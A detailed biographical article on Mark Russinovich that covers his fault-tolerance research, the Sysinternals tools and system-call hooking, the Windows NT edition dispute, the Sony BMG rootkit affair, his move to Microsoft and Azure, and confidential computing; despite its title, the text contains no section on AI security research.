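# Mark Russinovich: from Sysinternals to Azure CTO and AI security research

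## Education, Sysinternals and Windows Internals, 1989–2005

Mark Russinovich is an American computer engineer who wrote a widely used set of diagnostic tools for Windows, exposed the hidden software on Sony BMG's music CDs in 2005, and has published research on the security of AI models since 2023. Microsoft, his employer, lists him as a Technical Fellow, its most senior rank for engineers; chief technology officer of Azure, its cloud computing platform; and deputy chief information security officer (deputy CISO) for Azure, responsible for security risk in that part of the company.

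Russinovich earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 and a master's at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1990, then returned to Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate under Zary Segall. His doctoral thesis, *Application-transparent fault management* (1994), and two conference papers address how to recover an application's work after a program crashes or a machine fails. Most applications contain no code for this, and rewriting them all would be expensive, so Russinovich put the recovery mechanism into the operating system, where it works without changes to the application.

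The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls hardware, memory and files on behalf of all other programs. Mach 3.0, the research system Russinovich used, had a deliberately small kernel (a microkernel) and left much of the usual work to a separate server program, which in this case supplied the services of 4.3 BSD, a version of UNIX. *Application transparent fault management in fault tolerant Mach* (Russinovich, Segall and Siewiorek, 1993) described a mechanism for this system called the sentry. Applications get their services from the UNIX server, so code placed there can observe their requests and add its own operations.

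Designers can put different policies on top of the sentry to decide how to handle a fault. To detect faults, the three researchers tried assertions, which check whether an expected condition holds. To recover from faults, they tried checkpoints, in which the system periodically saves a running program's state to disk and, after a failure, restarts the program from the last saved state. This loses whatever happened after the save. Another policy added a journal of the program's inputs, which the system could replay to bring the program back to roughly where it had been.

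Russinovich and Segall (1995) reported in *Fault-tolerance for off-the-shelf applications and hardware* that keeping the journal added less than 5% overhead, that a checkpoint typically suspended the application for under ten seconds, and that the saved data took up less than 20 MB of an ordinary hard disk. The 5% overhead is small, but a ten-second pause is harder to accept in an interactive program. How much the pause matters depends on how often the system takes a checkpoint.

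From September 1994 Russinovich was a research associate at the University of Oregon, where he worked with Bryce Cogswell, a researcher who also had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. They published together on replaying program execution, which is close to the journaling work, and from December 1995 on the internals of Windows 95. In February 1996 Russinovich moved to NuMega Technologies to work on performance monitoring for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business machines. That September he became a consulting associate at Open Systems Resources (OSR), a firm specialising in file systems and drivers. A year later he joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, where he stayed until March 2000 and helped develop a way to speed up web servers by running part of their work in the kernel.

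Russinovich did the work that made his name alongside these jobs. In 1996, he and Cogswell founded Winternals Software to sell commercial Windows tools and started a website for free ones, first called NTInternals and later Sysinternals, as he recalled ten years later in *On My Way to Microsoft!* For nearly four years, he had both an employer and a company of his own. His joint articles with Cogswell gave his address at NuMega in May 1996, in *Examining VxD Service Hooking*, and at OSR by January 1997.

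### How Regmon and Filemon record what a program does

An ordinary Windows program cannot operate the disk or the network card directly. Instead it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to do things like list the files in a folder or open one of them. Many system calls involve the Registry, a central database where Windows and other programs keep their settings. A driver is code that runs inside the kernel with the kernel's privileges. Most drivers operate hardware, but the Sysinternals tools used drivers that did not.

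A program's system calls show what it is doing. Windows NT could notify a program that something in the Registry had changed, but not what, and it had no facility for intercepting system calls. *Windows NT System-Call Hooking* (Russinovich and Cogswell, 1997) explained how to do it anyway by hooking, or intercepting the calls so that added code can record them or change their results.

Their method depends on how NT finds the kernel code for each request. When a program opens a file, a Windows library checks the request and passes it to NTDLL, a thin layer of code that puts a number into a processor register and switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel uses the number as an index into a table of addresses and runs the routine at the indexed address. All programs share the table in practice, so a driver that overwrites one entry with the address of its own routine intercepts that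 call from every program on the machine.

Regmon, the tool they built on this (NTRegmon in the article), works as follows.

1. The user starts a window program, which loads Regmon's driver into the kernel and tells it to begin.
2. The driver saves the addresses of eleven kernel routines that deal with the Registry and writes the addresses of its own routines into their places in the table.
3. When any program opens, reads, changes or deletes a Registry entry, the kernel follows the table to Regmon's routine, which notes the program's name and the entry it wants.
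4. Regmon's routine calls the original one, so the program gets its normal answer, and notes the result.
5. The driver stores a line of text about the whole exchange, and the window program periodically collects these lines and displays them.

After a program opens a Registry entry, it refers to the entry by a handle, a number from which users couldn't identify the entry. Regmon therefore keeps its own table of handles and names from the moment it starts. If a program opened the entry before then, the user sees only the number.

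The method was also fragile because it relied on the table's position in memory and the numbers of the calls, which were undocumented. Opening a Registry key, for example, was call 77 in NT 3.51 and call 81 in NT 4.0. Russinovich and his co-author told readers not to use hooking in code that had to survive future releases of NT. They thought it worthwhile for a diagnostic tool, which could be updated for each release of Windows.

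Filemon monitors file activity as Regmon monitors Registry activity, but it works differently. NT passes file requests down a chain of drivers as packets, and it lets one driver attach itself above another. *Examining the Windows NT Filesystem* (Russinovich and Cogswell, 1997) explains that Filemon's driver attaches itself above the one that manages a disk drive, reads each packet on the way down and picks up the result on the way back. When NT can probably answer a request from memory, it takes a shortcut that avoids creating a packet. Microsoft's driver kit did not document this shortcut, and a driver that ignored it soon crashed the machine.

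A case from Russinovich's blog at Sysinternals shows what such a record is good for. He was looking for programs that poll, meaning that they check again and again whether something has changed instead of waiting for a notification, and so keep the processor busy for nothing. Regmon's trace showed a process belonging to MSN Desktop Search, a Microsoft program, reading the computer's name from the Registry about four times a second. He suspected that the process was not after the name as such, and that it was repeatedly calling some Windows function which happened to read the name each time. To check, he attached a debugger, a tool that can halt a running program and show its state, and set it to stop at the next Registry query. Regmon had told him which program was responsible, what it read and how often. For the reason he had to go into the code. (The worst offenders, in his experience,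 included the background services of major antivirus products.)

### Free tools and paid products

Regmon and Filemon show events as they happen. Process Explorer shows which programs are currently running, which program started each one, and which files and code libraries each has open. Autoruns lists the programs that Windows starts automatically when the machine boots or a user logs in, so it is a natural place to look for unwanted software. RootkitRevealer, a later tool that looks for software that hides itself, was important in the Sony BMG affair. In November 2006, Process Monitor replaced Regmon and Filemon on recent versions of Windows.

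An early tool, NTFSDOS, caused some alarm because it let a computer running MS-DOS, Microsoft's older and much simpler system, read disks in NT's own format, NTFS. Anyone who could start a machine from DOS could therefore bypass NT's file permissions. Russinovich and Cogswell replied in a September 1996 article that the tool did not break NT's security and only showed why people need to lock up their machines. Their reply is sound as far as it goes, because NT enforces its permissions only while it is running.

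Russinovich and Cogswell wrote everything on the site themselves. They told visitors in *About Us* that there was no anonymous team behind it and that they generally could not give technical support. Their business was Winternals, in Austin, Texas, where Russinovich was chief software architect and Cogswell was chief technical officer. It sold products such as Administrator's Pak, a collection of tools for repairing damaged systems, and Defrag Manager. Some of its products extended the free tools, including NTFSDOS Professional and enterprise editions of Regmon and Filemon.

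The free tools also helped advertise the paid products. Winternals sponsored the November 2000 issue of Russinovich's *Systems Internals Newsletter*, which went to Sysinternals readers, and the March 2006 issue still promoted the company's products. People who had solved a problem with Filemon were an obvious market for repair software from the same developers. It is unclear how many of them bought anything, but Winternals employed about 85 people by 2006, according to Network Computing's *NWC Interview* (2006) with Russinovich. Microsoft's support staff relied on the free tools too, and *Sysinternals at Microsoft* (Russinovich, 2005) lists the company's support articles that referred to them.

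### Windows NT Workstation and Server

Russinovich used the same skills to check software companies' claims about their products. His first target was SoftRAM 95, a memory-extending program by Syncronys Softcorp and the second best-selling Windows product of 1995. According to Sysinternals' *Our Publications*, he broke the story that it was a fraud. In August 1996 he, Cogswell and the writer Andrew Schulman analyzed the program in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers. A month later Schulman published a finding by Russinovich about Microsoft.

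Microsoft was then releasing Windows NT 4.0 in two editions. Workstation retailed for about $260 and Server for $730 or $1,080, depending on the number of client computers the licence covered. The test version of Workstation had refused network connections from more than ten internet addresses. Microsoft (1996) dropped that limit on 19 July, after feedback from testers, but continued to say that Workstation's licence required customers to use Server for more than ten web connections. Customers who wanted to run a public website on NT therefore had to buy the more expensive edition, which included Microsoft's own web server and left them little reason to buy another. Netscape, which sold a competing web server, estimated that 70% of its server customers on NT were using Workstation.

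Microsoft justified all this by citing technical differences between the editions. According to the *InfoWorld* columnist Nicholas Petreley, a company representative told a roomful of the paper's editors that the source code compiled into two different kernels and no setting could make the Workstation kernel behave like the Server one.

Schulman (1996), in *Differences Between NT Server and Workstation Are Minimal*, reported that the two editions had identical kernel files. His publisher, O'Reilly & Associates, had a stake in the dispute because it sold its own web server. David Solomon, who taught courses on NT internals, had pointed to a single kernel function that determines which edition is running. Russinovich traced that function's result to the Registry. In NT 3.51, the edition depended on one setting, ProductType, which any user could change with the editor Microsoft supplied. NT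 4.0 added a second setting that had to match the first, or the machine would crash during startup. The NT 4.0 kernel also monitored the settings, reversed any change to them, and displayed a warning that the user was violating the licence.

Two months later, Russinovich (1996) gave the full technical account in *Inside the Difference Between Windows NT Workstation and Windows NT Server*. He compared the installation CDs file by file and found that about 200 of roughly 2,500 files differed. Roughly 100 came only with Server, 10 came only with Workstation, and the other 90 or so were plain-text setup files. All the other files, including the kernel, were identical.

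The two editions of Windows NT, Workstation and Server, did behave differently. At startup, the kernel read the setting that identified the edition and adjusted about 25 internal variables directly and many more indirectly. On a large machine, Server created ten high-priority worker threads (lines of execution inside a program), while Workstation created five. Server also let a foreground program run twice as long as Workstation did before giving another program a turn, and a background program six times as long. These choices suited Server to sharing files over a network and Workstation to switching between applications at a desk. Other differences had no such purpose. The driver that shares a machine's files over a network allowed ten simultaneous connections on Workstation and effectively any number on Server. Microsoft's BackOffice programs would not install on Workstation, but in tests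 they ran properly there once someone had bypassed the installer's check.

Microsoft quickly conceded the main point. Jonathan Roberts, a marketing manager, told *PC Week* that both editions were in the same binary file because that made them easier to build and test. He added that the Registry setting triggered 48 changes in the kernel, which led to 700 more settings outside it. Schulman replied that these were configuration switches like those users had always set themselves, and noted that two other Microsoft spokesmen had each explained the number 700 differently. *Microsoft pitch or kiwi fruit salad, Sir?* (da Silva, 1996) reported that the head of Microsoft in Australia still called the editions "very different products" and attributed their common kernel to good engineering.

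Russinovich was right on the facts, and *PC Week* found that a Workstation with altered settings served web pages as fast as Server, within the margin of error. The argument over price is less one-sided. Thurrott (2002), in *Making Windows Client into a Server, 2002 Edition*, compared the two editions to Toyota and Lexus cars that are identical under the sheet metal, and said that Microsoft had every right to sell one product at two prices. Schulman did not really dispute that. He objected to Microsoft telling customers they were paying for a different operating system, and would have accepted an openly described licence for more users with extra programs bundled in.

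The finding did not end the licence limit. Microsoft had announced the removal of the technical limit about two months before Schulman's article, although Tim O'Reilly, Schulman's publisher, attributed the removal to the finding in *The Ten-Connection Limit in NT Workstation* (1997). Russinovich had written a program, NTTune, that hooked system calls to get past the watcher and switched a machine from one edition to the other. He gave it only to journalists, so that they could test the claim without him helping anyone break a licence. According to a companion page to his article *Differences Between Windows NT Workstation and Windows NT Server* (1996), Microsoft changed the kernel in NT 4.0's first and second service packs to stop NTTune working. He updated the program both times, and Microsoft then gave up.

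### The Windows Internals books

Russinovich and Cogswell studied Windows without access to its source code, though some readers assumed they had it. *Inside NT Internals* (Russinovich, 1997) explains their method. They first listed the functions that the kernel makes available to other code, because the names alone reveal a good deal. They then stepped through a function with a debugger as it ran, usually several times, to see what it called and in what order. They used a disassembler on the parts that mattered, to turn the compiled file back into readable processor instructions, and from these Russinovich worked out by hand what the original source code had probably looked like. This took him about 20 minutes for a very simple function and could take several hours for a complex one.

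He warned that this kind of analysis was "highly prone to simple errors", and he made some himself. In a 1997 *Windows NT Magazine* column on how NT shares out processor time, for example, he wrote that threads have no preferred processor by default. Sysinternals later published a correction explaining that Windows assigns one to every thread. His column ran from 1997 to 2001 and covered memory, the boot process, file systems, security and much else, so by the end of the decade he had explained a large part of the system in print.

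Russinovich and David Solomon co-wrote *Inside Microsoft Windows 2000*, which Microsoft Press published in September 2000. It was the third edition in a series that Helen Custer began in 1993 with *Inside Windows NT*. Four years before the book came out, Russinovich had written in his article on the two editions of NT that "Microsoft doesn't want you to read this article", according to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*.

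The books explain to programmers and administrators how Windows works internally. The fourth edition, *Microsoft Windows Internals* (2004), covers Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and adds material on system startup, the internals of the Registry, and how Windows manages services and storage. Alex Ionescu joined Russinovich and Solomon for the fifth edition in 2009 and the sixth in 2012. Russinovich also wrote two guides to the Sysinternals tools with Aaron Margosis, *Windows Sysinternals Administrator's Reference* (2011) and *Troubleshooting with the Windows Sysinternals Tools* (2016).

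Co-writing the book changed Russinovich's relationship with Microsoft. He had first dealt with the company when his tools exposed bugs in Windows, which led to many discussions with the Windows team about how to fix them. In the late 1990s he set out to improve the relationship, and he told Network Computing that work on the book brought him "a great deal of access to the Windows team". He and Solomon gave regular seminars on Windows internals to Microsoft, and the company licensed their twelve-hour video course for its staff around the world. But Russinovich did not see the Windows source code until 2006, after Microsoft had bought Winternals.

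## The Sony BMG rootkit and Microsoft's purchase of Winternals, 2005–2006

A rootkit is software that hides files, running programs or settings from the user and from security tools. The name comes from UNIX, where full control of a machine is called "root" access. Intruders in the mid-1990s used the first rootkits to gain that access and hide the code they left behind. Windows rootkits appeared in 1999, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal*, and soon anyone could download one.

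Many rootkits hook system calls, as Regmon did. Regmon returned the kernel's results unchanged, but these rootkits first remove some entries. A program that lists a folder then gets every file except the hidden ones, and an antivirus program that relies on the same list never scans them.

Russinovich and Cogswell wrote RootkitRevealer to find rootkits. The Princeton computer scientists Felten and Halderman explain its method in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*. The tool first lists the computer's files through the ordinary system calls, which a rootkit can alter. It then makes a second list by reading the disk directly. If a file appears only on the second list, something is probably hiding it. The comparison needs no catalogue of known malicious programs, so it can detect previously unknown rootkits. But it cannot show who installed a rootkit or why, and it also flags harmless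 software that hides its files.

### The scan and the hidden driver

In late October 2005 Russinovich was testing a new version of RootkitRevealer on one of his own computers when it reported a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden program. He described the finding on his blog on 31 October, and Hettinga forwarded the post to a cryptography mailing list the same day (*Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, 2005).

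Russinovich found nothing with Process Explorer and Autoruns, so he used LiveKd, his tool for examining a running machine's kernel with a debugger. He printed the kernel's table of system-call addresses. Every address should have been inside the kernel, but several pointed to Aries.sys, one of the hidden drivers.

The Aries driver hid the folder from listings, but anyone who knew the folder's name could still open it. Russinovich opened it, copied the driver to an ordinary folder and disassembled it. He found that the driver hid every file, folder, Registry key and process whose name began with "$sys$". He confirmed this by adding that prefix to the name of a copy of Notepad, which then vanished.

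Mika Stahlberg of F-Secure, a Finnish security company, later showed MIT Technology Review the same effect with the Windows calculator. When he started the calculator, Task Manager listed it as calc.exe. He closed it, renamed the file $sys$calc.exe and started it again. The calculator was running, but Task Manager no longer listed it because Aries had removed it from the list of processes that Windows returned.

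After Russinovich removed the cloak, he saw that most of the hidden files carried the name of First 4 Internet, a British company that sold a product called XCP. A news article mentioned the company's deals with record companies, including Sony. Russinovich then remembered a CD he had bought from Amazon, *Get Right with the Man* by Van Zant, which would play on a computer only in its own player and allowed at most three copies. When he played the disc, one of the previously hidden programs immediately became busier, and he used Filemon to confirm that it was communicating with the player.

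XCP was digital rights management (DRM) software, which limits what buyers can do with a recording. When another media player tried to read the disc, XCP's drivers replaced the music with random noise. A hidden file recorded how many copies the user could still make. A user who found that file could have reset the count, which gave First 4 Internet a reason to hide it.

The disc came with no uninstaller, and the licence agreement did not mention that. Russinovich deleted the drivers and their Registry entries by hand and restarted the computer, and his CD drive disappeared from Windows. One of the deleted drivers, Crater.sys, had joined the chain of drivers that served the CD drive, much as Filemon's driver does for a disk. Windows will not start a device when a driver registered in its chain is missing. Only the operating system's own account could change the part of the Registry that held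 the registration, so Russinovich used PsExec, another Sysinternals tool, to run the Registry editor under that account. He removed Crater's entry and a similar one for a second driver, restarted again, and got his drive back, a repair few owners of a Van Zant CD could have made.

The rootkit used system-call hooking, which Russinovich and Cogswell had pioneered on Windows with Regmon in 1996, according to *Inside Sony's Rootkit* (Russinovich, 2005). They had also published Regmon's source code for some years, and parts of it ended up in NTRootkit, a sample rootkit that anyone could copy. Russinovich thought First 4 Internet had probably started from NTRootkit, based on the structure of Aries. The company, citing legal action, declined to answer MIT Technology Review's questions, so his inference remains unconfirmed. System-call hooking was already becoming obsolete, because 64-bit editions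 of Windows were designed to crash when they detected a change to the system-call table.

### Who found it first

John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer consultancy in Manhattan, had been finding the same files on his customers' machines since the summer. When he deleted them, the CD drives stopped working, and he usually had to reinstall Windows. On 30 September he found the files on his own PC and traced them to *Touch*, a Sony BMG album by Amerie that he had just played. He emailed his logs to F-Secure. Its researchers bought another protected disc, confirmed the rootkit with their own detection program, and realised over the next two weeks that any malicious program could use it to hide.

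F-Secure told Sony about the rootkit on 17 October. F-Secure's director of research, Santeri Kangas, thought the only solution was to stop distributing that version of XCP. According to Kangas, First 4 Internet planned instead to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and to give an uninstaller to customers who asked. F-Secure held back its public report until the uninstaller was ready, as was customary in the security business. The day after Russinovich's post, FitzGerald (2005) wrote on a security mailing list that some people there had also known about the rootkit for about a week but were "honour bound" to keep quiet.

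Russinovich was the first to publish, without contacting Sony BMG, though Guarino and F-Secure had found the rootkit before him. F-Secure followed with its own analysis on 1 November. People had gone on buying the discs while F-Secure waited, but Russinovich's post revealed the "$sys$" prefix to malware authors before most users had a safe way to remove the rootkit. In less than two weeks someone had released Troj/Stinx-E, a program that used the prefix to hide itself and let outsiders take over a computer through a chat network. It did not spread far. Players of the online game *World of Warcraft* also used the prefix to hide cheating programs from the game's checks.

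Russinovich thought the press had exaggerated this danger, because a virus could just as easily bring its own rootkit. He worried more that users could not update or remove software they could not see. A security flaw in a hidden component would stay on the machine permanently, and if a hidden driver crashed Windows, the user could not find the cause. He had found a bug in Aries that could crash Windows.

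### The contact with Sony's server

Sony executives had denied that the software contacted the company, but a reader's comment on Russinovich's blog contradicted them. MIT Technology Review identifies the source of the tip as Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student. In *More on Sony* (2005), posted on 4 November, Russinovich described recording his computer's network traffic while the CD's player software started up. The player sent a number, apparently identifying the album, to a Sony web address, and seemed to be checking for new artwork and lyrics. He doubted that Sony was doing anything with the data, but its servers could record each time someone played a disc, along with the computer's internet address.

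First 4 Internet replied in the comments that the player only checked for a new banner to display. It called the communication "one-way" and said that no information about the consumer went back. Russinovich answered two days later in *Sony's Rootkit* (2005) that the player had to send a request to fetch a banner, and that an ordinary web server records requests. He added that First 4 Internet did not control Sony's servers and could not vouch for what they kept. Felten and Halderman confirmed that the requests created entries in the server's log. Sony BMG's lawyer, Jeffrey Cunard, later gave a more careful defence, saying that the company would never disclose the internet addresses and had never linked them to information that could identify a person.

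### The patch and the uninstaller

Sony BMG had by then issued a patch that removed the cloak and left the copy protection in place. It worked by unloading Aries while Windows was running, which Russinovich considered dangerous. First 4 Internet called this "pure conjecture" and said that the patch used standard Windows commands. He replied with a sequence of events that would cause a crash:

1. A program makes a system call, and the kernel follows the altered table to a routine in Aries.
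2. The program's thread executes the first few instructions of that routine, and Windows then gives the processor to another thread.
3. The other thread carries out the patch's command and removes Aries from memory.
4. The first thread resumes where it left off, but the memory there no longer holds the routine, and Windows crashes.

The argument is correct, though Russinovich accepted that a crash was unlikely. He also ran NTCrash2, his program that sends random invalid data to Windows. An ordinary system returned error messages, while one with Aries installed crashed. The test exposed a separate bug, a failure to check incoming data, so it did not settle the argument about the patch. It did undermine the company's assurances about the quality of its driver.

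The patch was a free download, but to get the uninstaller, a customer had to fill in a form, wait for an email, fill in a second form and wait again. Russinovich suspected that Sony hoped people would give up. First 4 Internet said that it needed an email address to send the program and that Sony BMG used the addresses for nothing else. Russinovich quoted Sony's privacy policy, which allowed the company to share customers' details and send them promotions.

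Users who persisted and ran the uninstaller were left with a new security hole. It installed a small component that let Sony's web page communicate with the computer, and Matti Nikki discovered that any other website could use the component to run its own code. Felten and Halderman verified this on 15 November. They found that the component would download and run a program from any address a web page supplied, without checking the address or the program, and that it remained after XCP was removed. They called it a greater risk than the rootkit. Halderman and Jeff Dwoskin then wrote a free tool to disable the component and released it on Freedom to Tinker (*Archives for November 2005*, 2005).

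Felten and Halderman also examined MediaMax, copy protection by the American company SunnComm that Sony BMG used on other CDs. MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed itself permanently even if the user rejected the licence agreement, and its uninstaller had the same kind of flaw. They did not think the similarity between the two rival companies' products was a coincidence. To stop copying, the seller of a CD has to get software onto a computer against the owner's wishes and then keep the owner from removing it. Spyware writers face the same two problems and solve them in the same ways.

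### Recall and settlement

Thomas Hesse, Sony BMG's president of global digital business, at first dismissed the matter, telling National Public Radio on 4 November that most people did not know what a rootkit was, "so why should they care about it?" A week later the company stopped making CDs with XCP, and on 14 November it announced a recall and free replacements. Its spokesman, Cory Shields, later said Sony BMG had never intended to put software that caused security concerns on its discs.

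Security companies had also been slow to respond. In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, Bruce Schneier (2005), a prominent security specialist, criticized them but made an exception for F-Secure and Sysinternals. He noted that McAfee added detection only on 9 November and that Symantec released a tool to remove the cloak only on 11 November. Microsoft announced on 13 November that it would remove the cloak too. Garms, in *Sony DRM Rootkit*, described Microsoft's plan to add detection to its anti-spyware program and to the malware removal tool it updated each month.

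MIT Technology Review counted 52 albums with Sony BMG's copy protection and, citing press reports, 2.1 million discs sold. The figures vary with what people counted. Felten and Halderman reported about 20 titles with XCP and about 50 with MediaMax. Nobody knows how many buyers played the discs on a Windows computer. Dan Kaminsky, an independent researcher, found traces of the rootkit in 131 countries and estimated it had reached at least hundreds of thousands of machines.

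Consumers sued in several states, and their lawyers combined the cases in a federal court in New York. Russinovich served as an expert for one of those lawyers, Scott Kamber. In *Sony Settles* (2005), he wrote that he had taken no direct part in the negotiations but had advised on the terms and approved of the result. The parties filed the proposed settlement on 28 December 2005, and EFF's *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection* (2006) reported the judge's final approval on 22 May 2006. According to Digital Trends' *Sony CD copy protection case settled*, buyers of an XCP disc could exchange it for a clean one and receive either $7.50 and one free album download or three free album downloads. MediaMax buyers got only downloads. Sony BMG also accepted two years of independent oversight of its copy protection but admitted no liability.

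Some readers of Russinovich's blog were angry about the terms because $7.50 would not pay for an hour of computer repair. In December 2006 Sony BMG also agreed to pay $1.5 million to California and Texas. It then settled with 40 other states, which brought the total to $5.75 million, according to Virus Bulletin's *Sony rootkit settlement costs escalate* (2007). Russinovich had wanted a law requiring all software companies to explain in plain English what they were installing and to supply an uninstaller.

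### Norton SystemWorks and the Windows Metafile flaw

Users of RootkitRevealer had been sending Russinovich scans that showed a hidden folder called NPROTECT. It belonged to Norton SystemWorks, a Symantec utility package that kept copies of deleted files there and hid the folder so that users would not erase them by accident. After the Sony affair, he bought the package and tested it. He could open the folder by typing its full name, and files he copied into it did not appear in Norton's list of the contents, so malware could have hidden there.

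This time Russinovich contacted the company first. He wrote about the cloak in *Rootkits in Commercial Software* (2006) only after Symantec had quickly agreed to remove it and published a warning. According to eWeek's *Symantec Caught in Norton Rootkit Flap*, Symantec credited both Russinovich and F-Secure with the discovery and considered the risk very low. It objected to the word "rootkit" because it thought the word implied malicious intent. Russinovich's definition covered any software that hides things from standard tools, whatever the motive, but he agreed to say "rootkit-like" for products meant to help the user. He still thought no company ever had a good reason to use the technique. Microsoft had faced the same problem with the backup folder for Windows XP's System Restore and had solved it with permissions that kept users out.

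The same month, Russinovich examined an accusation against Microsoft. Windows Metafile (WMF) is a picture format that stores drawing commands instead of a finished image. One command registers an abort procedure, a routine that Windows calls during printing to check whether to stop. Windows took the routine's code from the picture file, so an attacker who got someone to open a picture could run any code on that person's computer. Steve Gibson, a software developer, argued in *The Windows MetaFile Backdoor* (2006), an episode of the podcast Security Now!, that Microsoft appeared to have designed this in deliberately.

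Part of Gibson's case was that the code in his test file ran only when he gave the command certain impossible lengths, as if they were a password. Russinovich (2006), in *Inside the WMF Backdoor*, found a more mundane explanation in the Windows code. Windows called the abort procedure after every command in a file except the last. Gibson's file contained only one command, so the procedure would normally not run. The false lengths made Windows miscalculate its position in the file and continue as though more commands followed.

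This ruled out the password theory. Russinovich had less evidence about Microsoft's motives, and he admitted that he was guessing why the original programmer had put code inside picture files. He pointed out that the format dated from a time when Windows trusted all code, and that the developers of WINE, which reproduces Windows functions on other systems, had copied the flaw without noticing anything odd. He concluded that the behaviour was intentional but poorly designed.

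### Microsoft buys Winternals

Microsoft announced on 18 July 2006 that it had bought Winternals, but did not disclose the price. The purchase included the company's commercial recovery and data protection products and the Sysinternals site, which had about a million visitors a month. Microsoft had not yet decided what to do with the products (Microsoft, 2006). Russinovich told his readers that some of the products would become part of Windows or other Microsoft software, that the Sysinternals tools would remain free, and that he would keep writing his blog.

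Cogswell became a software architect in the Windows Component Platform Team. Russinovich joined the Platforms & Services Division, which was responsible for Windows, as a Technical Fellow. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Winternals Acquired* (2006), only 14 people at Microsoft held that rank, including the database researcher Jim Gray. Jim Allchin, the division's co-president, said he had been interested in Russinovich for some time.

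Analysts at Directions on Microsoft wondered whether Russinovich would be as free as before to criticise Microsoft and other companies. That September, Network Computing asked him whether he could discuss another Sony rootkit as openly if he found one. Without saying that he would be able to publish, Russinovich replied that he expected he could still bring about change, but "it will likely be through different channels than before".

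## Windows, Azure and the deputy CISO post, 2006–2026

Russinovich joined Microsoft towards the end of its work on Windows Vista. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, he worked on the kernel and on getting Windows to run on ARM processors, the kind used in most phones. In January 2010, when Thurrott interviewed him, he was on the Windows core architecture team, which advised the groups designing new versions of Windows.

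Russinovich said Vista had "overreached in some areas" because Microsoft pursued technologies and features first and only later considered when they would all be ready. His example was a feature for sharing things between two nearby laptops. For Windows 7, the planners started with a three-year schedule and worked out what would fit. They still misjudged some features and cut others, but on a much smaller scale.

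### The move to Azure

Dave Cutler, who created Windows NT, left to start the Azure project just as Russinovich joined the Windows group. Russinovich was disappointed, and he told CIO he had thought the interesting work was still in Windows. He changed his mind as planning for Windows 8 began. Mobile devices need a central place to store and exchange data, and he came to think the cloud would disrupt the industry even more than the devices would. Hardly any of the software for running applications on that scale existed yet, so he saw the cloud as a new operating system.

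Azure launched commercially in February 2010, and Russinovich joined in July. He gave that date to SecurityWeek and again in a 2026 Open Source Security Foundation podcast. Softpedia (2010) reported the move that December.

*Mark Russinovich Discusses Windows Azure* (Deuby, 2011) describes Russinovich's work on the design of the fabric controller, the software that manages Azure's servers and deploys customers' applications to them. He called it the kernel of Azure. A data centre had tens of thousands of machines, and Microsoft installed a new version of the controller every month. The system could not yet manage resources across data centres, so customers could not ask Azure to run an application in one region and keep a standby copy in another. As a Technical Fellow, Russinovich had no direct reports and had to get things done by persuasion. He also maintained the Sysinternals tools alone,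 because Cogswell had retired in October 2010.

Microsoft appointed Russinovich chief technology officer of Azure in 2014. Petri's *TechEd 2014 Interview* still introduced him as a Technical Fellow, so the appointment probably came after that May conference. CIO, which interviewed him in the month he was appointed, wrote that the appointment formalized a role he had been performing for several years. He similarly told OpenSSF that he has been "effectively in the same role the entire time".

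In this post, Russinovich sets Azure's technical strategy and architecture, and he has also explained its failures. In February 2013 Azure went offline because a security certificate, which lets computers verify each other's identity, had expired. Microsoft had renewed the certificate but not installed it on the servers, because the larger update that included it was delayed. Russinovich concluded that a cloud operator has to compare its intended configuration with its actual one. He also said that Azure's engineers first installed new code on a small part of the service, compared its behaviour with that of the old code, and extended it only if nothing looked wrong.

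### Three novels

Russinovich has also published three thrillers about a computer security expert, Jeff Aiken. He began *Zero Day* in 2005 and finished it just before joining Microsoft, but it did not come out until March 2011. The novel is a warning that terrorists could use malicious software as a weapon. The idea dated from 2001 and 2002, when such software was spreading quickly. He told Deuby that the software was amateurish and unfocused, yet it caused so much trouble that Microsoft put other work aside to make Windows XP more secure. He thought he could do far more damage from his home office, with almost no research, and that people like those behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 would want such a weapon.

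*Trojan Horse* (2012) is about Chinese state espionage, and *Rogue Code* (2014) is about an attack on the New York Stock Exchange. Russinovich later had to deal with espionage in his own job.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Anyone who controls the machine, such as a cloud provider or an intruder, may then be able to read the data from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates even from the operating system. The processor can also issue an attestation, a proof of what code is running in the enclave, which customers can check before they send any data.

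*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes open-source Microsoft software for building shared services on this hardware. In one example, a group of financial institutions runs a banking service together on rented machines, although the institutions do not fully trust each other or the owner of the machines.

1. A user's computer opens an encrypted connection that ends inside an enclave on one of the service's machines, called nodes.
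2. The node currently in charge runs the banking program inside its enclave and changes the two balances.
3. It encrypts the change, adds it to the end of a ledger and sends copies to the other nodes.
4. At intervals the node calculates a short code from the whole ledger and signs it. If anyone alters an earlier entry, the code no longer matches.
5. Once a majority of the nodes hold the signed code, the transfer is final, and the user can get a receipt that proves it to outsiders.

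The institutions vote on changes, such as a new version of the program, and by default more than half must agree. A new node receives the keys to the data only after its attestation shows it is running an approved version.

The owner of a machine cannot read the encrypted ledger or alter it undetected, but could replace it with an older copy whose signature is still valid. A node that restarted from that copy would be missing the latest transfers without detecting the loss. The framework therefore requires a crashed node to rejoin as a new member and catch up from the other nodes, rather than resume from its own disk.

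This protection slows programs down. On five nodes, a simple program for storing and retrieving short messages handled 64,800 writes and 881,000 reads a second inside enclaves made with SGX, Intel's version of the technology. Without SGX, it handled 118,000 writes and 1.24 million reads. Howard and colleagues hoped that newer hardware would narrow the gap, and cited early tests in which an AMD alternative slowed programs by only 2–8%.

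Customers still have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have broken SGX's protection several times. The design also assumes that the code inside the enclave is correct and that the operator is not deliberately trying to take the service down. Even so, it keeps the cloud provider from reading the data, and Microsoft uses the framework in commercial services such as Azure Confidential Ledger. Russinovich is one of the paper's 15 authors. The names after Howard's are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

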